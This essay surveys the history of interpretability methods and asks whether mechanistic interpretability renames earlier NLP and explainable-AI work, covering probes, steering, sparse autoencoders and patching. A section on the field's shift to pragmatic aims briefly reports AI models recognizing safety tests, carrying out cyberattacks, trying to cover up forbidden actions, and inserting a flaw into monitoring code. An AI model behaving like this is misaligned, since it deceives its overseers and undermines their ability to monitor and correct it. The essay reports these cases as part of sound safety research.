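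| Probe | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes for the copying, no for the whole prediction | Yes |

A saliency map shows how sensitive the network's "dog" score is to each pixel. This sensitivity is a real property of the network, and anyone can check it by changing the pixels slightly. But the map doesn't show what happens between the pixels and the label. People also tend to infer more from it, such as that the network "looked at the snout", and this claim is much harder to refute because it doesn't predict anything definite.

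Ayonrinde and Jaburi provide a more detailed test for probes, taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Under this test, activations represent a property, such as being a noun, only if three conditions hold. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model perform worse. And inserting the information where it doesn't belong must be able to mislead the model, for example into treating a verb as a noun. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Ablation can show that the model uses it, and activation patching can show that the model can be misled. Meeting the stricter standard therefore largely means combining tools that critics describe as old.

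The induction-head account describes how parts of the model that certainly exist work together. It also makes a risky prediction that disabling the head that records which token came before should stop the induction head from finding the right place to copy from. However, the two heads are only part of the path from the input to the predicted word, so the account is adequate as an explanation of copying but has gaps as an explanation of everything the model does with the sequence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a close match is an explanation of a network that does modular arithmetic, the kind of addition used on a clock face. They say that some other mechanistic explanations match less well at each layer, and that substituting them for part of the computation noticeably changes the model's performance.

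The definition lets defenders clearly distinguish a circuit from a saliency map. It is less useful for answering NLP researchers, whose own causal experiments can meet it too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also draw on causal abstraction, a theory that other researchers had introduced by 2019. Geiger, Icard and Potts have argued since 2020 for using it to explain AI models. A definition from 2025 also can't show what standard mechanistic researchers applied in 2021, or whether their work meets the definition now.

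### Philosophers on the whole system

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) defends this approach using the philosophy of science. Kästner and Crook describe explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many methods, identify the situations where people need explanations, and match a method to each situation. They think this often works. LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and other methods can show a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision. But Kästner and Crook argue that even a large collection of such results won't show how the system works as a whole, so no one could use them to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. They compare this to studying the brain with EEG, which measures electrical activity but can't reveal the brain's structure.

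Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that learned from the internet to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A saliency map might highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the apple. When Goh and colleagues examined the model's internals, they found neurons that respond both to pictures and to text. This finding explains the mistake and suggests that other labels will cause similar ones. Kästner and Crook point out that such a weakness would be dangerous in a system that scans for weapons at an airport. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to properly understand what it can and can't do.

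An explainable AI researcher could object that the field already has "global" methods, which describe a whole model instead of one decision. Kästner and Crook reply that none of these comes close to what they want. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a model's output changes on average as one input feature changes. It covers the whole model in a sense, but it doesn't describe any of its parts.

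Kästner and Crook recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a function down into smaller functions, working out which part performs each one, and trying to put the system back together. Olah's team did all of this with the curve detectors. Kästner and Crook add that the team tested the neurons on artificial images to rule out the possibility that they were responding only to a few familiar curved objects. The neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled in or not. Kästner and Crook regard the handmade copy of the circuit as a severe test, meaning one that the team's hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

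But Kästner and Crook don't treat mechanistic interpretability as a separate field. They want explainable AI researchers to adopt it, which puts them closer to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka than to anyone who considers the two fields distinct. They also say its distinguishing feature is the systematic way researchers combine methods, "not the methods it uses". A critic who thinks the methods are old could agree with this. They mention that probing derives from a technique for analysing patterns of brain activity, which suggests that NLP researchers weren't the first to have the idea either.

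They also use the term broadly and count Zou and colleagues' representation engineering as an example. This is probably the work that Belinkov criticized, so a project can fit their description and still be accused of reinventing earlier methods.

Their examples are also narrower than their conclusion. The curve study explains one function in the early layers of an image classifier, and researchers understood CLIP's mistake by finding certain neurons, without explaining the whole network. Both cases are good evidence that looking inside a model can explain things that input scores miss, but they don't show that anyone can explain a large model as a whole.

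### What a new framing can add

The commenter who told Casper that a new framing can reveal unnoticed consequences of old ideas was relying on an earlier LessWrong post, *Nothing new productive reframing*. The post responds to a similar complaint that bloggers on the site rediscover famous philosophers' ideas and pretend to have had them first. Its best examples come from physics. Lagrange and Hamilton restated Newton's mechanics in new mathematical forms, which played a key part in the development of quantum mechanics that Newton's own form did not. Potential energy began as a trick for simplifying calculations about gravity, and it's now hard to imagine physics without it.

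Most people who replied to the post agreed, but some thought writers should still acknowledge the earlier version. One said that people who rediscover an idea usually sincerely believe it is new, and that pointing out the connection helps others link it to things they already know. Another added that if nobody points it out, readers who know the older work can't easily tell whether the new version is worth reading. A third passed on a story about a yeshiva, a Jewish religious school, where everyone celebrated when someone recognized that a student had rediscovered an earlier writer's argument, and celebrated more the older the writer was.

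This was close to Casper's own worry. He thought the post didn't show that reframing is reliably good, and it didn't make him glad that researchers were doing "redundant work in isolation". In replies to other readers, he said isolation is usually not good and that he didn't know what anyone had gained from having separate literatures on superposition and entanglement.

The examples from physics suggest how a defender could answer him. Physicists value Lagrange's version of mechanics because it let them do things that were much harder with Newton's. A defender of "superposition" would need to find a result that the term helped researchers reach and that the literature on entanglement hadn't already provided. Sparse autoencoders are a plausible candidate, because researchers built them to separate features that superposition had mixed together. This defence doesn't excuse missing citations,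 though, since a physicist can use Lagrange's equations and still credit Newton.

### The goal has moved

All these defences, especially the argument from goals, describe mechanistic interpretability as its founders imagined it. Since 2025, two of its best-known research teams have moved away from that vision.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (1 December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had shifted over the past year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now works directly on problems that it thinks must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) to go well. It chooses problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage over others, and measures its progress with experiments.

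In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described two cases that had influenced him. The first was Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first appeared to show no misaligned behaviour. But the model was very good at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" with those on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference. The model then no longer seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so the researchers could resume looking for misalignment. Nanda considered this work important and said that the ambition of near-complete understanding had been useless for it.

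The second case was the research on sparse autoencoders that Nanda's own team did for most of 2024. For the first half of the year, the team tried to improve how well autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and Nanda didn't think he had learned much. The team then began testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. They were good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate, linear probes and steering vectors did better.

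These results support the critics' case. Probes were a standard tool in NLP years before the DeepMind team tried to beat them, and subtracting one set of activations from another is arithmetic of the kind word2vec made popular in 2013. The change of direction also brings the team closer to the engineer's standard Casper used in 2023. After years of work on its original goal, the team found some older and simpler methods more useful, though this doesn't show that the goal was the same as anyone else's.

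Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its interpretability team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives much more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss problems. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have done things that need explaining, such as carrying out cyberattacks on real systems and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

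Investigating an incident like this means finding out why a particular model took a particular action and explaining it to others. Nanda gives a similar example, in which a model inserts a serious security flaw into monitoring code. The developers would need a rigorous account of what happened and why, partly because the model might simply have been confused. This is much closer to explainable AI's traditional question of why a system gave one particular output than to recovering source code. The people asking are safety researchers, not loan applicants, and they can examine the model's activations, but the goals differ much less than they did in 2020.

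The meaning of the name has also changed. In 2026 a LessWrong writer warned newcomers that texts from before 2024 use "mech interp" to mean reverse engineering a network's representations and mechanisms. The writer said the term now covers any technique that uses a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict its behaviour, and that people call the original project "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One reader found it perverse to call linear probes "mechanistic" and asked whether people really did this. Someone answered yes and linked to posters from that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. The newer usage matches the broad technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe described in 2024.

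Even Ayonrinde, who helped write the strict definition, has worked on tools that don't meet it by themselves. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading out the concepts a language model represents in its intermediate layers. They say that it finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. A list of concepts can be a very good starting point for a causal explanation, but it doesn't show how one concept leads to the next.

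*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more general version of this point about activation oracles, tools that answer questions about a model's internal state from its activations. It describes them as closer to "a learned interface over activations" than to mechanistic explanations, and says that usefulness isn't the same as understanding. It doesn't reject pragmatic research, but it asks researchers to be honest about which one they are aiming for.

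Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on the original project of reverse engineering networks. It lists people from both communities, including Olah and Sharkey as well as Belinkov, one of the NLP researchers who had complained about the neglect of earlier work.

The recent changes also don't alter what earlier papers were trying to do. *Curve Circuits* tried to recover an algorithm, which saliency maps did not attempt. This difference in goals is still a good reason to distinguish ambitious reverse engineering from methods that score inputs, but a poor reason to treat everything now called mechanistic interpretability as separate from explainable AI. It was also never a strong reason to separate mechanistic interpretability from the work of NLP researchers who were already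 studying what happens inside language models.

### Where the two sides disagree

The people in this dispute agree more than their arguments may suggest. Casper, Nanda, Lindsey and Geiger all co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Defenders can admit that many of the tools predate the field, and Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that some of the results are new.

Critics and defenders of mechanistic interpretability disagree partly over whether its methods are the same as earlier ones. Critics see probing and ablation under new names, while a defender would say that the later versions add steps that let researchers draw stronger conclusions. One can check this by comparing the procedures. Defenders also believe that mechanistic researchers require stricter evidence than their predecessors did, which is a claim about published experiments as well as definitions. The remaining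 disagreement is about citations. Critics think that mechanistic researchers overlook much relevant work and waste effort as a result, whereas a defender can say that researchers in every field forget some of their precursors and usually lose little by it.

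## Probes, concept directions and sparse features: what was already there

The claim that mechanistic interpretability renames older methods is easiest to test on methods that read information from a network's activations, because most of them can be written as a short formula. Nearly all of them involve finding a direction. If a layer has a thousand neurons, its activations for one input are a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space gives each neuron a weight. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single score, which might show how strongly the layer represents "noun" or "true".

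### Probes

A linear probe calculates one such score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and each row of W holds the weights for one category. b adds a constant to each category's score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Researchers train W and b on labelled examples and leave the network unchanged.

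Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers they studied, a probe on an early layer mislabelled 94% of images and a probe near the output mislabelled 31%, with error falling almost steadily in between. The network calculates later layers from earlier ones, so the later layers can't contain more information about the image, but they arrange the information in a form that a simple classifier can use more easily.

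The idea of probing is older than the name. Alain and Bengio credit Montavon and colleagues (2011) with a similar starting point, and Barez and colleagues list two studies from 2015 among the work that popularized probing. By 2016 Allyson Ettinger, Yossi Adi and others were training probes on sentence representations to test whether these encoded properties such as sentence length. Probing was therefore at least seven years old when Jacob Andreas complained in 2023 that people were reinventing it again.

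NLP researchers had also learned how probes can mislead. A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, even if the network has done nothing useful with the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. In their real task, the probe has to name each word's part of speech from 45 options. In the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same throughout, so "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with this. A probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then compared the two results:

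selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one's control score shows that it can memorize almost anything. Reducing its extra layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

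Selectivity can also change what researchers conclude about a network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore be partly due to word identity being easier to decode from it.

Other researchers soon criticized the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a control but points out that a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in a control task it always has the same tag, so the task is fairly trivial and unlike natural language. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, which counts the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. By 2020, researchers could choose among several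 published ways of checking a probe.

Researchers now probe for more ambitious properties than parts of speech. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's hidden layers to recognize whether a statement was true. Li and colleagues found that the activations of a model that plays the board game Othello encode the state of the board, and that editing those activations changed the model's behaviour to match. A network that keeps track of a game board is much more surprising than one that distinguishes nouns from verbs, so these findings are new, but the procedure of training a classifier on activations is old.

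The editing has precedents too. Barez and colleagues credit Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) with first showing that a trained probe can steer a model's behaviour. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues, who came from NLP, introduced amnesic probing, in which researchers remove what a probe has found and see whether the model gets worse at its task. If w is the probe's direction, they replace the activations h with

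h − (h·w / |w|²) w

This subtracts the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then performs much worse, it was probably using that information. If it doesn't, the model may still have been using the information, because networks often store the same information in more than one place.

Recent researchers sometimes reuse the old checks and credit their source. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers paste them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting each activation's position. The researchers therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control. In one version, they shuffled the labels among activations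 from the same position. All 50 of their main probes beat this control, so the probes had detected something besides position.

### Contrast-consistent search

An ordinary probe for truth needs someone to label statements as true or false, which is a problem when checking a model on questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without the labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

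Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Researchers run the model on both and record its activations. They subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from those for each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the last word. Then they train the probe to give each text a probability of being true.

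The probe multiplies the activations by weights, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is Alain and Bengio's formula for two categories, and only the training is different. Exactly one of the two texts is true, so their probabilities, p₊ and p₋, should add up to one, and one of them should be close to zero. Burns and colleagues turned these requirements into two penalties and trained the probe to make their sum small:

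loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

| p₊ | p₋ | Penalty for inconsistency | Penalty for indecision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Together, the two penalties push the probe towards labelling one text true and the other false. It could avoid the penalty for inconsistency alone by outputting 0.5 for every text, or the penalty for indecision alone by outputting 0 for every text.

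Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards particular words. An ordinary probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, which Burns and colleagues treated as the ceiling. They then tried starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. With these prompts, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

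Stephen Casper thought the approach was promising but argued that "contrastive probing" would be a much better name. He also argued that the method is self-supervised rather than unsupervised, because it needs matched pairs of true and false statements. This second point is mostly a matter of taste, since a computer can generate the pairs and nobody has to know which statement in a pair is true.

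He has a better case for "contrastive probing". Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method without the special loss. They subtracted the activations for one text in each pair from those for the other and took the direction along which these differences varied most. This method was right 70.1% of the time, about one point less than CCS, which suggests that most of CCS's accuracy came from the contrast between the two texts.

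Casper was right about the citations. Burns and colleagues call their classifier a probe, but they cite no earlier paper on probing. Casper also pointed to a 2021 paper as an example of probing without ordinary labels, so even that part of their idea had some precedent.

The older literature would have been useful here. CCS never receives labels, so it can't memorize them, and Hewitt and Liang's main worry applies to it much less. But NLP researchers had also worried that a probe might pick up a related property, and this applies to CCS more. Its loss can be low for any property that is true of one text and false of the other. On questions about taxes, for example, the probe might learn which answer a particular political party would give. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a similar point. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the texts, which is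 the last word, but the next most prominent difference may not be the model's knowledge.

This follow-up and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), which appeared a year after the original CCS paper, both describe CCS as training a linear probe and cite Alain and Bengio. The original paper's failure to cite them was a fault, but researchers who built on the method soon corrected it. CCS was also more than an old probe under a new name, because it could be trained on questions whose answers nobody knew.

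### Concept vectors and steering

Researchers can read a score from a direction, and they can also add the direction to another vector. Word2vec's arithmetic does this with "king" minus "man", which acts as a direction for royalty.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used directions to explain image classifiers. To find one for "striped", they trained a two-category probe, a linear classifier that separates pictures of striped things from random pictures using one layer's activations. They called the direction given by the probe's weights, which is at right angles to its boundary, a concept activation vector.

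They then calculated how much the network's "zebra" score would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along this direction v:

sensitivity = [score(h + εv) − score(h)] / ε, as ε shrinks towards zero

Each zebra picture gives one value, and the final result is the share of these values that are positive. If that share is well above one half, stripes generally count in favour of "zebra".

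Kim and colleagues recognized that even a meaningless set of pictures would produce a direction. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its results consistently differed from one half. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed a similar worry two years later.

The work of Kim and colleagues belongs to explainable AI, and it complicates the contrast that Olah drew with saliency maps. They also criticized those maps, citing evidence that randomized networks produce maps similar to those of trained ones and objecting that each map explains only one picture. They cited Alain and Bengio and the word2vec research for the idea that directions can carry meaning. So by 2017 at least some explainable AI researchers were studying networks' internal representations and acknowledging the earlier work they drew on.

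Steering applies a direction to a model while it is running. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a very simple version. Researchers run a language model on two contrasting prompts, such as an angry one and a calm one, and subtract the activations of one from those of the other. They multiply the difference by a number c and add it to the activations at the same layer while the model responds to a new prompt:

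new h = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Steering a language model looks a lot like the h + εv in the formula for sensitivity. But Kim and colleagues calculated the effect of an infinitely small push on one score, whereas someone who steers a language model gives it a large push and reads what it writes. The difference matters because the effect of a tiny push can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one, and because text can reveal side effects that a single score can't.

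But steering wasn't entirely new either. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, point out that as early as 2015, researchers edited the output of image generators by changing the generators' internal representations of concepts. For language models, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes a search for a vector that makes a model produce one chosen sentence when inserted into its activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* cites this work and replaces the search with a subtraction, which takes much less computation.

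*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) later improved the subtraction by averaging the differences over hundreds of pairs of prompts, because a single pair is noisy and doesn't work consistently for different behaviours. But according to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), several research groups had found that the effects still vary a lot from one behaviour to another and that steering can be counterproductive. These failures show why the intervention is a real addition to probing. A direction can separate angry prompts from calm ones almost perfectly and still be a poor way to make a model calm, and probing would not reveal this.

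The work of Zou and colleagues is a good test of the charge because Yonatan Belinkov seems to have singled it out. They divide their approach into reading and control. To read honesty, for example, they give the model pairs of prompts that differ in whether they call for honesty, subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, and take the direction along which the differences vary most. This is almost the same as the simpler method that Burns and colleagues had tested alongside CCS. Zou and colleagues list ordinary linear probes and differences between averages as alternatives for this step.

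For control, they add the direction to the activations, subtract it, or remove it altogether. Their formula for removal is

R − (R·v / |v|²) v

Apart from the letters, this is the formula for amnesic probing.

"Representation Engineering" (Zou et al., 2023) added prompts that ask the model about a concept, so that its activations are more likely to represent it. It also calculated new directions for each input, which controlled the model significantly better than using one direction for every input. It covered a wide range of concepts, including honesty, emotion and the pursuit of power.

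TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues tested three versions of the Llama 2 model on it. The models averaged 32.3% when the answer choices were scored in the standard way, by the probability the model assigned to each. They averaged between 57% and 61% when the choices were scored by a direction for truthfulness, depending on which examples were used to find the direction. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that reading a direction shows only a correlation, and they set out further experiments that would show whether the model uses the direction, depends on it, or can recover a lost ability when researchers restore it.

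Their presentation gave critics more to object to. In the introduction, they contrast circuits with a view from neuroscience that explains thought by patterns across whole populations of neurons, and write that this view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". That is hard to reconcile with years of research on the geometry of word vectors, or with their own related-work section, which says they build on a long line of research. The current version cites word2vec, Kim and colleagues, Alain and Bengio, Elazar and colleagues, and a 2022 review of probing by Belinkov himself. But Belinkov complained when the paper first came out, and researchers often add references later, so we can't tell from the current list whether his complaint was fair at the time.

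The new name has also had some of the effect that critics feared. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists probing among earlier approaches and says representation engineering "takes a different approach" because it compares activations on contrasting inputs. Readers of the survey wouldn't learn that a probe also finds a direction by comparing activations on different kinds of input, or that Zou and colleagues treated probing as one way to read representations. Only the control half of representation engineering goes beyond an ordinary probe, and NLP researchers had already done some of that.

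### Sparse autoencoders

To find a direction with a probe or a pair of prompts, a researcher has to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions at once without that choice. The mathematics behind it, called sparse coding or dictionary learning, is older than all the methods above.

Let h be the list of numbers to describe, D the dictionary, and z the amount of each dictionary item to use. Then Dz should be close to h, and most of the entries in z should be zero. One can write both requirements as a single quantity to minimize:

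|h − Dz|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. If λ is 0.1, using one item in the amount 1 leaves an error of 0.02, for a total of 0.12. Using three items in amounts that add up to 2 removes the error but gives a total of 0.2. Minimizing the total therefore selects the one-item description, even though it is slightly less accurate.

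In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this approach on natural images and compared the resulting dictionary with the responses of cells in the visual cortex. According to Barez and colleagues, the match was surprisingly good. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors, turning each one into a longer vector of mostly zeros. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues did something similar with SPINE, which used a sparse autoencoder, and people found the resulting dimensions much easier to interpret than the original ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe list SPINE and half a dozen other papers as evidence that NLP researchers had long been interested in sparse representations.

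In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken, trained sparse autoencoders on activations inside transformer language models. Cunningham's objective, as Barez and colleagues give it, is the same sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. Older methods usually had to search for the best z separately for every h, which would take far too long with a modern language model. An autoencoder instead trains a small network, the encoder, to predict z in a single step. This was an important practical advantage, but SPINE had it too.

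The main difference is what h represents. A word2vec vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, whereas a transformer's activations at "bank" depend on whether the text is about rivers or money, and also on its language, its tone and what is likely to come next. A dictionary for these activations can include features that don't belong to any one word, such as a feature for legal disclaimers.

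Scale changed as well. A language model produces new activations for every token it reads, so the data is practically unlimited, and by 2024 researchers were extracting millions of features from a single model. Training at this size exposed problems that needed new solutions. For example, an autoencoder can reduce its penalty without making z any sparser by shrinking the amounts in z and lengthening the dictionary items, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the items. The penalty also tends to make z too small even when a feature is clearly present, so several later designs choose which features are active separately from how strong they are.

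The language model also makes causal tests possible. A table of word vectors produces no text, so researchers could only ask people what a dimension seemed to mean or try the vectors on some other task. With a transformer, they can increase one feature while the model is running and see whether the output changes as the feature's label predicts. Barez and colleagues report that some features pass this test. Passing is better evidence for a feature than a list of texts that activate it, but the test takes more work and researchers never run it on most features.

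The charge of renaming is weak for sparse autoencoders. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues) uses "dictionary learning" in its subtitle, and "sparse autoencoder" was also an established term, so a search for either could find both the old work and the new. A critic can still say that the method was inherited, and Barez and colleagues agree that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of work in sparse coding. The 2023 teams deserve credit for showing that the method works inside large language models, which nobody could have learned from word vectors alone.

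### Superposition and entanglement

Casper's most detailed example of renaming concerns the theory behind sparse autoencoders. He wrote that polysemanticity (when a neuron responds to several unrelated things) and superposition are the same thing as entanglement. Casper traced "entanglement" in deep learning to work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2012, and noted that by 2022 there were enough papers on it to fill a survey. He complained that *Zoom In* mentioned this literature only once and without a citation, although "entanglement" was the more standard term at the time.

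Two small examples show where the equation fails. Imagine a network that describes faces by age, a, and by how much they smile, s, using two neurons:

neuron 1 = s − a

neuron 2 = s + a

Both neurons respond to both factors, so the representation is entangled. It is a rotated and rescaled version of one in which each neuron responds to a different factor. But there is no superposition, because the network stores two features in two dimensions. No information is lost, because adding the two neurons and halving the result gives s exactly, and subtracting neuron 1 from neuron 2 and halving the result gives a.

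Suppose a network has to store three features in two neurons. It can represent them as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we measure how far the activations extend along its arrow and treat negative readings as zero. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0, as they should. If the first two features are present together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which become ½, ½ and 0, so both features seem half as strong as they are. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the activations are the same as for an input with none of the features.

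Superposition therefore works well only when features are rare. If each of the three features occurs independently in one input out of ten, two or more of them occur together in about 3% of inputs. If each occurs in one input out of a hundred, this falls to about 0.03%. The rotated code for faces, however, works just as well when every face has an age and a smile.

The two cases also need different remedies. Rotating the axes completely separates age from smiling, but no rotation can give three features their own axes in a two-dimensional space. Separating those features takes a dictionary with more items than the network has dimensions, which is why sparse autoencoders have such large dictionaries. In some parts of a transformer, rotation hardly matters. Barez and colleagues explain that the main stream of information between layers has no preferred axes, so we should expect its individual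 numbers to mix several features.

Casper equates both polysemanticity and superposition with entanglement, which is much closer to the truth for polysemanticity. "Polysemantic" and "entangled" both describe mixed neurons, while superposition is one possible cause of them. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature. They add that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so the success of these methods doesn't prove the superposition theory. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

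Casper himself mentions better precedents for superposition than the literature on entanglement. In 1989 Simon Thorpe studied what he called distributed coding, in which a representation can hold more concepts than it has dimensions. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues called words with several meanings "polysemous" and described their vectors as containing those meanings in "superposition", four years before *Zoom In* used nearly the same vocabulary.

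*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) went beyond naming the idea and gave an account of when superposition should appear and what it should look like. The researchers trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into a smaller number of dimensions and then reconstruct them, controlling how rare and how important each feature was. When the features were common, the networks stored only the most important ones. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store more of them than they had dimensions, often in regular arrangements such as triangles and pentagons.

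A defender of the new term also needs this kind of result, because the contrast between the two codes above depends on rarity and the number of dimensions, and neither is part of the meaning of "entangled". Elhage and colleagues discuss disentanglement, sparse coding and compressed sensing (recovering sparse signals from a few measurements) as related work. Casper acknowledged that they did this much more thoroughly than *Zoom In* had.

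Casper had a stronger complaint about another paper from the same group and year, whose method makes the neurons in a layer compete so that fewer are active at once and each is easier to interpret. He pointed out that competition between neurons was a familiar remedy for entanglement, and that even AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, used a form of it. He thought the paper hardly engaged with this earlier work and so made its technique seem more novel than it was. That criticism holds even if superposition and entanglement are different, because the method itself has clear predecessors.

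## Ablation, patching and attribution: what was already there

Reading a direction from a network's activations shows what information they contain, but to learn what a part of the network does, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes, or estimate how it would. Critics say mechanistic researchers inherited these methods too. The history of these methods is easier to follow than that of probes because most of the important papers cite one another.

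### Removing parts of the input and the network

In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph, covering one part at a time, and recorded how much an image classifier's prediction changed at each position. If the "dog" score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the square covers the snout, but stays at 0.9 when it covers the grass, the classifier relies on the snout and not the grass. Explainable AI researchers call this method occlusion, and it is ablation applied to the input.

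Other researchers changed or removed parts inside networks. In 2019 Anthony Bau and colleagues changed individual neurons in translation models and found they could control features of the translation such as tense. The same year, Paul Michel and colleagues removed many of the attention heads from trained transformers with little loss of accuracy. Mechanistic researchers don't claim to have invented ablation, but some have argued for better replacements for the removed part.

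Setting a neuron to zero is the obvious way to ablate it, but this may ruin the output even if the neuron carries no useful information about the current input. Suppose the neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and the next layer works properly only when it receives roughly 10. Setting the neuron to its average of 10, instead of zero, removes only the variation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave this argument in *Interpretability in the Wild* after zero ablation produced noisy results in their experiments.

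"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small chooses the last word of sentences about two people. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Across such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the other one 99.3% of the time. To ablate an attention head, the researchers replaced its activations with their average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This average still carries the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name. The ablation therefore tests whether the head's information about the particular names matters, which is much more specific than whether the head matters at all. Replacing activations with zero has the same weakness as covering part of an image with a grey square, since the model may respond to the replacement itself.

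### Patching in 2020

Activation patching takes the replacement value from one other input instead of an average. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used it to study gender bias in language models. They adapted it from a branch of statistics that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may affect an illness directly, and also indirectly by giving some patients a headache that leads them to take aspirin, which affects the illness too. In a language model, the intermediate step can be a neuron or an attention head.

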